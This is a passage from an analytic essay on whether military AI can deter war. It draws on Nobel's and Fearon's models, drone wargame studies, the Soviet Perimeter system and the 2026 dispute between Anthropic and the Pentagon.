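Hartung also lists earlier technologies that disappointed their promoters, including the electronic sensors of the Vietnam War and President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Some failed outright, and enemies found cheap countermeasures to others. This record is strong evidence against promises of easy victory but weaker evidence against deterrence by denial, because a defender only has to make the attacker doubt that the attack will succeed.

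### What follows if rivals proceed

Karp wrote in 2023 that America's adversaries would not pause for "theatrical debates" about military AI: "They will proceed." Palantir repeated the sentence in 2026. Karp was partly answering an open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI and had more than 33,000 signatures by then. The letter was about general-purpose models. Refusing to build AI weapons is a separate proposal, and someone could reasonably accept either without the other.

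Drezner thinks the argument that everyone else is doing it sounds like something from high school. He says a better reason would be that AI greatly increases military power, which he concedes might be true once the military has fixed the problems. Meyer's *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex* (2023) noted that the public had seen no conclusive evidence of rapid Chinese progress. That objection is weaker now, since Ved Shinde's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (Lowy Institute, 2026) names China among the powers quickly building AI into their military planning.

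Suppose rivals do proceed. In the island example, the island is again worth 20 to the attacker, and the expected loss from retaliation is 15.

| Who has AI weapons | Chance of success | G | Expected loss (pC) | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| Only the attacker | 0.8 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Both, and the advantages cancel out | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| Both, and the weapons favour attack | 0.8 | 16 | 15 | No |
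| Both, and the weapons favour defence | 0.2 | 4 | 15 | Yes |

The second row is Karp and Zamiska's best argument. If one side gives up a useful weapon and the other does not, that restraint can make war more likely. Critics who reply only that arms races are dangerous do not answer this argument, because a country that chooses to fall behind may also end up at war.

But the third row is no safer than the first, because keeping pace there only restores the peace that existed before anyone had the weapons. In the fourth row, keeping pace fails because the attacker still expects to win even though both sides have the weapons. "They will proceed" is therefore a reason not to abstain alone, but by itself it cannot show that AI weapons prevent war, since every great power had kept pace in machine guns by 1914 and war still broke out.

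The sentence also doesn't specify which AI systems to build, and it is hard to reconcile with the hope of exclusive control. If rivals will build advanced AI weapons whatever the United States does, exclusive control is impossible. Both claims can be true only if rivals keep trying to build these weapons and failing.

### The engineers' duty and Palantir's interest

From these claims Karp and Zamiska conclude that Silicon Valley's engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to help defend the country, because it made their success possible. Palantir says that if a Marine asks for a better rifle, we should build it, and that the same applies to software. But engineers can owe the country this debt without having to build everything a defence ministry might ask for. If a weapon would make war more likely, someone who feels bound to defend the country has a reason to refuse to build it.

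Karp's 2023 case for building AI weapons included limits, which put him closer to his critics than either side usually admits. He wanted barriers to AI programs connecting themselves to electrical grids, defence and intelligence networks and air traffic control, and said that the machine must remain "subordinate to its creator".

Palantir earns money from the policy that its executives recommend. Karp acknowledged in his essay that the company "has a stake in this debate", since American and allied agencies use its software to select targets, plan missions and study satellite images. In the published excerpt from their book, he and Zamiska complain that the Pentagon asked for only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, about 0.2 percent of an $886 billion budget. Palantir would probably benefit if that share grew. Hartung and Meyer both point out this financial interest, and Meyer makes the same point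 about Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who opposed a pause while investing in military AI companies.

An argument for a weapon can be right even when it comes from a company that sells the weapon, but readers then have reason to check the facts the seller has chosen and look for the ones left out. They also have reason to give less weight to the claim that the seller's own product will decide future wars, which is roughly what Gatling wrote in his sales literature.

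Much of the public anger at the 22 points was about their politics. DW quotes Cas Mudde, a Dutch scholar of populism, who called them pure technofascism. Such criticism may be justified, but the case for deterrence could still be sound.

### From open letters to military contracts

Many of the people who built modern AI began by opposing its use in weapons. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter on autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

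The signatories reached nearly the opposite of Nobel's conclusion. They accepted that using machines could spare a country's own soldiers, but feared that this would make governments more willing to go to battle. They also expected the weapons to spread quickly because, unlike nuclear weapons, they needed no costly or rare materials. They compared the weapons to the Kalashnikov rifle, which has deterred very few wars despite being deadly, cheap and widespread.

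Some employees of technology companies also opposed their employers' military work. In 2018 more than 3,000 people at Google signed a letter against its work on Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out work on weapons. In 2019 workers at Microsoft objected to a contract to supply headsets for soldiers, writing that they "did not sign up to develop weapons". Microsoft kept the contract, and Anduril, a newer arms company, took over the programme in 2025.

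Meanwhile, diplomats and human rights groups pressed for a binding treaty. The Nation (2023) describes a broad coalition for a ban, opposed by officials at the US State and Defense Departments who wanted rapid development.

The companies' own bans did not last. OpenAI prohibited "military and warfare" uses when it released ChatGPT in November 2022 but dropped the prohibition in early 2024, and protesters then gathered outside its San Francisco office. Google removed its pledge against weapons in February 2025. By March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI all had Pentagon contracts, according to *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* (Gioino, 2026).

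The fate of Maven suggests that Karp and Zamiska exaggerate when they treat the protests as a danger to the country. When Google withdrew, Palantir took on the work, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, and the American military later used the system in a war. One company's refusal does not stop its country if another capable company is willing to do the work. The protests may have delayed the Pentagon and deprived it of some talented people, but they did not cause the one-sided restraint that makes the second row of the table dangerous.

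### The Pentagon's AI strategy

By 2026 supremacy in AI was official American policy. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, who runs what the administration now calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, and followed them with a speech on 12 January. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes an "AI-first" agenda to be carried out at wartime speed. In its strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) promised to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance" and cited an order by President Trump that makes global dominance in AI national policy.

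The department had already launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give its three million personnel access to generative AI models, in December 2025. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, a senior official, as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the National Defense University in Washington, interprets the strategy as making AI central to national power and deliberately joining defence with economic competition.

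Michael was talking about victory rather than deterrence. An army that would win quickly can deter an attack by denial, but attackers also want to win quickly, so a rival watching American forces get faster cannot easily tell whether they are preparing to defend or to attack. Shinde objects that deterrence depends on imagining how the other side sees a crisis and stepping back from it in time, and that an emphasis on speed does not improve that skill.

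On 19 September Trump made a larger announcement, writing "I am forming the AI Force" and comparing it to the Space Force. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026) reports that he rejected technology leaders' warnings about the pace of AI and said he would not allow a slowdown. Klippenstein's *Trump Announces New "AI Force"* (2026) describes companies and experts rushing to say what the president must have meant. Graham's *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry* (2026) treats it as an idea Trump had floated. Congress would have to create a new military branch, as it did with the Space Force in 2019. The AI Force signals ambition, but it gives a rival nothing definite to fear because it has no stated mission, budget or set of weapons.

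### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the fifth point, Palantir says the question is who will build AI weapons "and for what purpose". During 2026 the American government and one of its suppliers disputed who decides the purpose.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes the terms and dates from the later court opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

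In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until the 27th to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

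Gioino reports that the government made a deal with OpenAI for classified missions after threatening Anthropic with the label, and that the Pentagon confirmed Claude had been key to its preparations for striking Iran. The dispute between the government and Anthropic put Palantir in a difficult position because its platform relied on Claude. Karp warned that if AI companies took away white-collar jobs and also let the military down, the government would nationalize their technology.

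The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California held that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent uses that the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defence work.

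On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label remains in force in the meantime.

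The government's side has an argument from deterrence. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes a hypothetical company that sells atomic bombs with a built-in switch that disarms them near cities, but keeps its own arsenal, on which it can override the switch. If a rival believed that a private company could disable American weapons in a crisis, it would lower its estimate of p, the chance of retaliation. A government that relies on the threat of retaliation therefore has good reason to want sole control over the weapons behind it.

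This argument applies poorly to the two limits that Anthropic kept. Unlike a hidden switch, a written limit is known to both sides in advance, so the department can plan around it by buying from someone else, as it did. The limit on surveillance concerns Americans, not the foreign powers that deterrence is aimed at. The limit on autonomous warfare removes one supplier from one use. If frontier models are still too unreliable to choose targets alone, that limit could even strengthen premise 5 of Nobel's argument, which requires that weapons act only as leaders intend.

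Anthropic's position also has a weakness. A company's terms of service are a weak safeguard against dangerous weapons, because a competitor can soon accept the work the company refuses. Lasting limits would have to come from a legislature or an agreement between governments.

### The case as Chinese officials make it

Chinese leaders also connect AI with deterrence. In his report to the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for "a strong system of strategic deterrence" and, in the same sentence, for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". He did not claim that AI would replace nuclear weapons, and China has also been enlarging its nuclear arsenal.

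Beijing's reason for building AI weapons resembles Karp's. In a 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, accused the United States of intensifying competition between the major countries, and warned that China risked falling a technological generation behind. From Beijing's point of view, the United States is the country that will proceed whatever anyone else does, and Hegseth's memoranda seem to prove it.

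The two governments differ on supremacy, at least in public. In a position paper on military AI submitted to a United Nations arms control conference in December 2021, China urged countries, especially major ones, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage," which it said could cause miscalculation and upset the strategic balance. This position is close to the theory of mutual deterrence. It is also what one would expect from the country that is behind, and China might abandon it if it took the lead.

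The word Chinese strategists use for deterrence, *weishe*, has a wider meaning than the English term. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's Academy of Military Science that appeared in English in 2005, gives it two functions: to dissuade an opponent from doing something, and to persuade it to do what it ought to do. The second is what Schelling called compellence. A Chinese officer who says that AI will strengthen deterrence may therefore mean compelling an opponent to act as well as preventing attacks. Karp's phrase, "the foundation of any effective negotiation with an adversary", is just as broad.

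Liao, in *The Technological Republic and the New State Capacity*, advises China to read Karp and Zamiska's book as both a confirmation and a warning. He agrees that the technology industry drifted away from public purposes, but thinks they push technology too far towards security and war.

AI weapons could deter an invasion of Taiwan or make one easier, depending on whom they deter. Taiwanese and American drones that could sink a Chinese landing fleet would deter an invasion by denial. Chinese drones that could keep American ships out of the same waters would also deter by denial, but they would deter the United States from defending Taiwan, which would make an invasion easier.

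## Whether AI power can be seen and feared in advance

Drones in the waters around Taiwan will deter an enemy fleet only if its commanders know about the drones before sailing and expect to lose ships to them. These conditions correspond to premises 1 and 2 of Nobel's argument, that an attacker must lose more from war than it could gain and that both sides must know this. Since 1945 everyone has known what a nuclear weapon does to a city. Governments find it much harder to judge a rival's military AI, and some AI weapons reduce the losses of whoever starts a war.

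### Why military AI is hard to judge from outside

During the Cold War, each superpower could count the other's missile silos and bombers in satellite photographs. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, compares AI to the internal combustion engine, a technology with many uses, rather than a kind of weapon. An analyst can photograph drones on an airfield but not the program that steers them. A software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing how it looks. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats drone production and deployment as detectable but expects autonomy to be very hard to verify.

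Even a rival that stole the software could not fully judge how well it would work, because its performance depends on its training data and the conditions in which it operates. A program that recognises tanks reliably in a desert may miss them in snow or under camouflage. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, warns that even the Pentagon lacks tools to predict the accuracy and robustness of its own algorithms. If the Pentagon cannot predict how its systems will perform in a war, Chinese analysts will struggle to do so too.

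A government could try to remove the doubt with a demonstration, as the United States did with the bomb. Wilner, Babb and Davis interviewed dozens of experts about this for *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence* (2021). One expert, Joe Burton, said that deterrence worked in the Cold War "because we knew what a nuclear explosion looked like", and that an AI capability nobody can demonstrate will not deter much.

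A nuclear test also gave rivals little help in protecting their cities, whereas a demonstration of AI may show an opponent how to defeat it. Richard Pinch, a former adviser to the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, called this "educating the adversary". When European authorities used AI to intercept people smugglers in the Mediterranean, the smugglers began sending out misleading mobile phone data. A military opponent with its own AI researchers could presumably find better ways to mislead such a system.

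### What demonstrations and wars reveal

Governments can still reveal some of what they have. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the United States did this successfully against the Soviet Union when it unveiled the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft. Soviet officers who saw photographs of the B-2 learned that it existed, but not how to detect it. Anthony Finkelstein, then the British government's chief scientific adviser for national security, told Wilner and colleagues that a government should do the same with AI, disclosing that its systems exist while hiding their technical details.

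Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they can duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. A large fleet of drones can meet both conditions, but a program that exploits one flaw in an enemy's network meets neither, because its owner may have no other way in and the enemy can repair the flaw.

Wars reveal more about weapons than exercises do. In Ukraine, drones now cause more casualties than any other weapon, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, so no general staff can doubt that they work. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect smaller wars to remain testing grounds that demonstrate and spread military AI.

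But people still fly most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control. An observer who counts burnt-out tanks can see that the drones are effective, but not how much the AI contributed. A land war also doesn't show how the same software would perform against ships in the Taiwan Strait, when the other side is jamming signals and has had years to study the software.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is the long period of ambiguity before it arrives. The title of her paper, in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), suggests that faster development could make relations between rivals more stable. Faster development might settle whether AGI is possible, but rivals would still have to guess what each army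 could do with it.

Demonstrations and wars therefore partly meet premise 2. Governments can learn that a rival has capable AI weapons, but they remain unsure how a war against those weapons would end. The political scientist James Fearon showed how that kind of uncertainty can lead to war.

### How disagreement about strength can cause a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that war destroys things both sides value, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war would have produced. He asks what prevents rational governments from making that agreement.

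Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1, such as a disputed territory. A thinks it would win a war with probability 0.7, and B thinks it would win with probability 0.6. Only one of them can win, so the two probabilities would add up to 1 if the states agreed about their relative strength. They add up to 1.3, so the states' excess optimism is 0.3.

If war would do 0.1 of damage to each side, A expects to get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting and will accept no smaller share in a settlement. B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Together they demand 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide, so no settlement satisfies both. If war would do 0.2 of damage to each side, A will accept 0.5 and B will accept 0.4. That leaves 0.1 to spare, so both will accept any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.6.

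In general, if A puts its chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r, and war would cost them c_A and c_B, an acceptable settlement exists when

p + r − 1 ≤ c_A + c_B

The left-hand side is the excess optimism and the right-hand side is the total cost of war. Nobel's argument is about raising that cost. AI weapons can change both the optimism and the cost, as some further invented numbers show.

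| Situation | p | r | c_A | c_B | Smallest shares they will accept | Can they settle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI weapons | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | Yes |
| War becomes terrible for both | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 | Yes |
| Hidden AI makes both more confident | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | No |
| Drones spare A's soldiers | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.65 + 0.4 = 1.05 | No |
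| B's drones make fighting costlier for A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.45 + 0.4 = 0.85 | Yes |

Disagreement alone does not fully explain a war, because the two governments could compare what they know. Fearon argues that they have reasons not to. A government may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it because showing it would help the enemy prepare.

His example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 percent if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to nearly 150 percent. Japan knew from its superior intelligence service where the Russians were weak, and it knew how much its own army had improved. If the Russians had known this too, they might have made concessions over Korea and Manchuria. But Japan could not explain its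 advantages to them without losing some of the surprise its plan depended on.

Military AI could put governments in Japan's position more often, because so much of its value depends on the enemy not understanding it. The Japanese could at least judge their own army, but two governments that openly compared their AI systems might still disagree about how the systems would perform in battle.

Uncertainty can also make governments pessimistic. If A and B each feared that the other's hidden AI was better and put their own chances of winning at 0.4, they would find it easier to settle. Wars such as those of 1904 and 1914 can make overconfidence look more common than it is, because historians study crises that ended in war more closely than those in which both sides backed down out of fear. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not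 sufficient, so whether a particular crisis ends in war depends partly on chance.

The inequality also limits how much hidden AI can matter. Excess optimism cannot exceed 1, even if both sides are certain of victory. So if each expects war to do it damage worth more than half of what is in dispute, some settlement is always better for both than fighting. The damage from an all-out nuclear war would far exceed half the value of any island. As long as leaders expect a war to become nuclear, misjudging the quality of the enemy's drones is unlikely to lead them to start one. Such mistakes are more dangerous when leaders think that the war will stay limited, or that AI could protect them from nuclear retaliation by finding the enemy's missiles first.

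### Weapons that spare the attacker's soldiers

Weapons without people on board can reduce the harm that war does to the side using them, whereas Nobel assumed that a new weapon would increase it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that the loss of soldiers' lives is a political barrier to war and that machines remove this barrier. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory also think that states might go to war more readily if fewer of their people would die.

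There is good evidence that governments are more willing to take some military risks with drones than with crews. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, cites studies in which American presidents, officials and the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. The Center for International Policy's *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons* draws on his work to note that both superpowers used uncrewed aircraft during the Cold War for reconnaissance that would have been politically impossible with crews. But sending a drone to take photographs is far from starting a war with another great power. Such a war would bring lost trade, bombed ports and the risk of nuclear retaliation as well as dead soldiers, so drones reduce the harm an attacker can expect from an invasion much less than from a raid.

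Cheap drones also help the defender. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, describes uncrewed systems as an important source of Ukraine's advantage over a larger enemy. In the island example, the attacker can replace some of its pilots with machines, but it still has to bring ships and troops into the open to hold the island, while the defender can hide its drones ashore and wait. Cheap drones may well increase the attacker's losses in an invasion more than they reduce them. They are more likely to reduce its losses in a blockade or a raid, where it never has to land.

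Drones are also poor at showing determination because using them risks little. Fearon points out that a threat is informative only if a less determined government would be unwilling to make it. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) describes one of Lin-Greenberg's exercises, in which officers could send a B-2 bomber or an uncrewed version of it. Some chose the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game", and many teams asked to send both.

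### What happens after a drone is shot down

If drones make clashes more common, it matters whether those clashes escalate. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran an experiment on this with 28 people who had military experience. He randomly divided them into seven teams, each playing American military planners in a crisis between two invented countries. In every game, one of the countries shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams read that it was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed aircraft and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan.

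| Plan | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crew (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Military operation to recover remains or wreckage | 1, only if easy | 2 |
| Diplomacy, threats or shows of force in place of strikes | 4 | 0 |

Players who had lost a drone joked about sending the other side a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An officer whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Even so, the teams that proposed strikes chose their targets carefully to avoid a wider war.

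Seven teams are a small sample, but the result was unlikely to be a coincidence. If three of the seven would have proposed strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. Lin-Greenberg also gave 158 American officers a similar story and asked each to choose a response on a five-point scale from doing nothing to an air strike. They chose milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued or captured, so the deaths in the wargame cannot be the whole explanation.

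Real incidents also suggest that states respond less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

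Since then, drones have spread to about 100 countries. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) uses the wargames, surveys and historical cases to conclude that drones are less destabilizing than many people feared. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports his finding that drones have led to more frequent use of force but little escalation so far. He also warns that drones do not prevent war. Other evidence suggests that governments are more willing to shoot at drones than at crewed aircraft. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players might be more willing to shoot down a drone if they expected no retaliation. In 2025, NATO countries usually tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their airspace, but when three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonia that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing.

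These findings apply less directly to a war between great powers. The players were American, and most of the evidence concerns remotely piloted aircraft. Lin-Greenberg leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous. The wargames tested how people react to losing an unarmed drone, but a government whose soldiers have just died in a drone attack may be much angrier. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* judges that drones' effects on escalation are not well or consistently understood.

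The restraint in these games is also weak support for Nobel's argument that terror deters war. Drones may make some crises safer, but not through terror. The players held back because losing a drone mattered so little, whereas Nobel expected governments to hold back because the losses would be unbearable.

### Which AI weapons would be terrible

Three uses of AI might be terrible enough to deter war in the way Nobel imagined: mass drone attacks, new weapons designed with AI, and cyberattacks on infrastructure.

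Mass drone attacks are the easiest to see coming, since a rival can watch the factories. Matching the explosive energy of the Hiroshima bomb, about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, would take five million drones carrying 3 kilograms each. But a large swarm aimed at civilians could kill a great many people with much less explosive, because a drone that finds its own target wastes far less of it than a bomb dropped on a city. The drones would still have to get within range of their targets and past the defences. Because an ocean separates the United States from China, each could use small drones to threaten the other's ships and bases more easily than its cities.

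AI might help design more destructive weapons. Generous and colleagues expect it to make the search for them much cheaper, because software can test thousands of designs where a human team would test a few. They wrote in late 2025 that they knew of no breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but added that another country would keep such a breakthrough secret. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone. An engineered disease could certainly cause terror, though much of it would come from the disease and not from the AI. Because the disease could spread back to the country that released it, an enemy might doubt that any government would use it.

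Generous and colleagues also worry that such a disease, or a sophisticated cyberattack, might be hard to trace. If an attacker expects not to be identified, the chance of retaliation (p in the inequality pC > G) falls towards zero. AI could then weaken nuclear deterrence as well, since a government has to know who attacked it before it can retaliate.

Cyberattacks on power, water and hospitals could cause widespread fear, but they depend on access that the victim does not know about. In 2023 American investigators discovered Volt Typhoon, a hacking operation that the United States attributes to China. According to *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, it had been inside critical American infrastructure undetected for years. During those years it could not deter the United States, because American leaders did not know about it. Once they knew, they had more reason to fear blackouts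 in a war over Taiwan, but their engineers could also start removing the hackers. Rendall and colleagues warn that before such a discovery, a government may enter a confrontation without knowing that the enemy is already inside its networks.

No drone, engineered disease or cyberattack is both as terrible and as visible as a nuclear weapon. Drones are the most visible of the three, and engineered diseases are the most terrible. Cyberattacks lose much of their force once the victim knows where to look.

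Some of these weapons may also be available to groups that are hard to deter because they have no cities to threaten. Paterson and Khalil (2026) report in *The ungoverned sky* that plots by domestic extremists to use drones have increased rapidly, as 3D printing and AI-assisted navigation make drones easier to modify. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, although human skill, not AI, had spread by then. In his paper for the Perry World House collection, Fearon expects AGI to leave the nuclear powers as vulnerable to each other as they are now, but fears that it could put weapons of mass destruction into many more hands.

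## Threats that a machine would carry out

Premise 3 of Nobel's argument is that each side believes the other's threat. Some strategists think that a machine could make nuclear threats easier to believe, because it would retaliate regardless of the consequences.

### Why a nuclear threat can look like a bluff

Suppose country A has promised to answer any invasion of its ally with nuclear weapons. Country B, which has a secure second strike, invades anyway. If A does nothing, it loses the ally, which it values at 20. If it keeps its promise, B destroys A's cities, which A values at 1,000. The promise was meant to prevent the invasion, so once B has invaded, A has no good reason to keep it. B can work this out beforehand, so it may not take the promise seriously.

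Throughout the Cold War, America's allies worried that it would not risk its own cities to defend them. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recall in *Out of the Loop* that the French president Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would really "trade New York for Paris".

The same logic applies in principle when B has attacked A's own cities, since killing millions of people in B would not bring back A's dead. In practice, anger and standing orders make retaliation much more likely in that case. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence in the historical record that nuclear threats achieve anything beyond self-defence, because threats made for other purposes are hard to believe.

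### Schelling's two answers

Thomas Schelling thought that a government could make a threat believable by giving up its freedom to back down, which he called commitment. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other driver can still prevent the crash. Nikita Khrushchev tried something similar in 1959, when he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if the West sent tanks to Berlin, although no such system existed at the time.

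Schelling's other answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the cliff's edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in to make him come back.

Suppose two governments, A and B, dispute a city worth 20 to A and 5 to B, and a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 for each. Neither would go to war for the city. But a 1 percent risk of war means an average loss of only 10, so A would rather run that risk than give up the city. B would rather give up the city once the risk passes 0.5 percent. If A takes steps that raise the risk to 1 percent, such as putting its forces on alert, B should back down, even though A would never deliberately start the war. Schelling described such crises as a "competition in risk taking". The side willing to run the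 greater risk wins, whether or not it has the better claim to the city.

Automation could serve both purposes. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter, who calls handing the decision to a computer perhaps the most extreme way for a government to tie its hands, since a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". In the inequality pC > G, if retaliation would inflict a loss of 300 on the attacker but has only a 1 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is 3. If a machine made retaliation 95 percent likely, the expected loss would be 285. A machine that might malfunction also leaves something to chance, whether or not its owner intends it.

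People would still have to build the machine, switch it on and leave it on. If the owner can stop it at the last moment, the opponent may expect the owner to do so, and then the threat is no more believable than one that people would have to carry out themselves.

### What the Soviet "Dead Hand" automated

The Soviet Union built the nearest real equivalent, a system called Perimeter, known informally as Dead Hand. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes it as "partially automatic" and dates its entry into service to 1985. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System* repeats the best-known account of how it worked, from a 2009 article in the magazine Wired. Combined with the descriptions by Schwartz and Horowitz, it gives these steps:

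1. Someone in authority switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors that measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they registered one, the system checked whether its communication links to the General Staff still worked.
4. If the links worked and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut itself down.
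5. If the links were dead, the system gave the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.
6. If the officers in the bunker chose to retaliate, special rockets would fly over the country and transmit the launch order to the surviving missiles.

On this account, Perimeter automated the judgment that the leaders were dead and the transfer of their authority, but a person still made the final decision. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* instead describes a machine that would have launched all the remaining missiles by itself. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and even about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, but most accounts include the transfer to human commanders. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that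 the system still existed and was on "combat duty".

The chance of retaliation, p, depends on whether a country is able to retaliate and whether it is willing. If each chance is 0.5, for example, p is only 0.25. De Gaulle's question was about willingness, whereas Perimeter addressed ability. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill everyone who could give the order to retaliate. Perimeter made retaliation more feasible, but the officers in the bunker still had to be willing to kill millions of people for a country that might no longer exist.

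WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes the Wired article, in which two men who worked on the system claim it had another purpose, to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who sees a warning of incoming missiles may feel that he must launch at once, before he loses the ability. If he knows that retaliation will follow even after his death, he can wait to see whether the warning is real. This is a good argument for the design, though the two men had reason to present the system favorably because they had helped build it.

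Perimeter could be useful while it was secret because it could calm a Soviet marshal who knew about it, but it could not deter Washington, which had never heard of it. The Soviet Union did not advertise the system, and it became widely known in the West only after the American analyst Bruce Blair wrote about it in 1993. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter an attack and destroys the world because the Soviet leader has not yet announced it.

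### A Dead Hand for the United States

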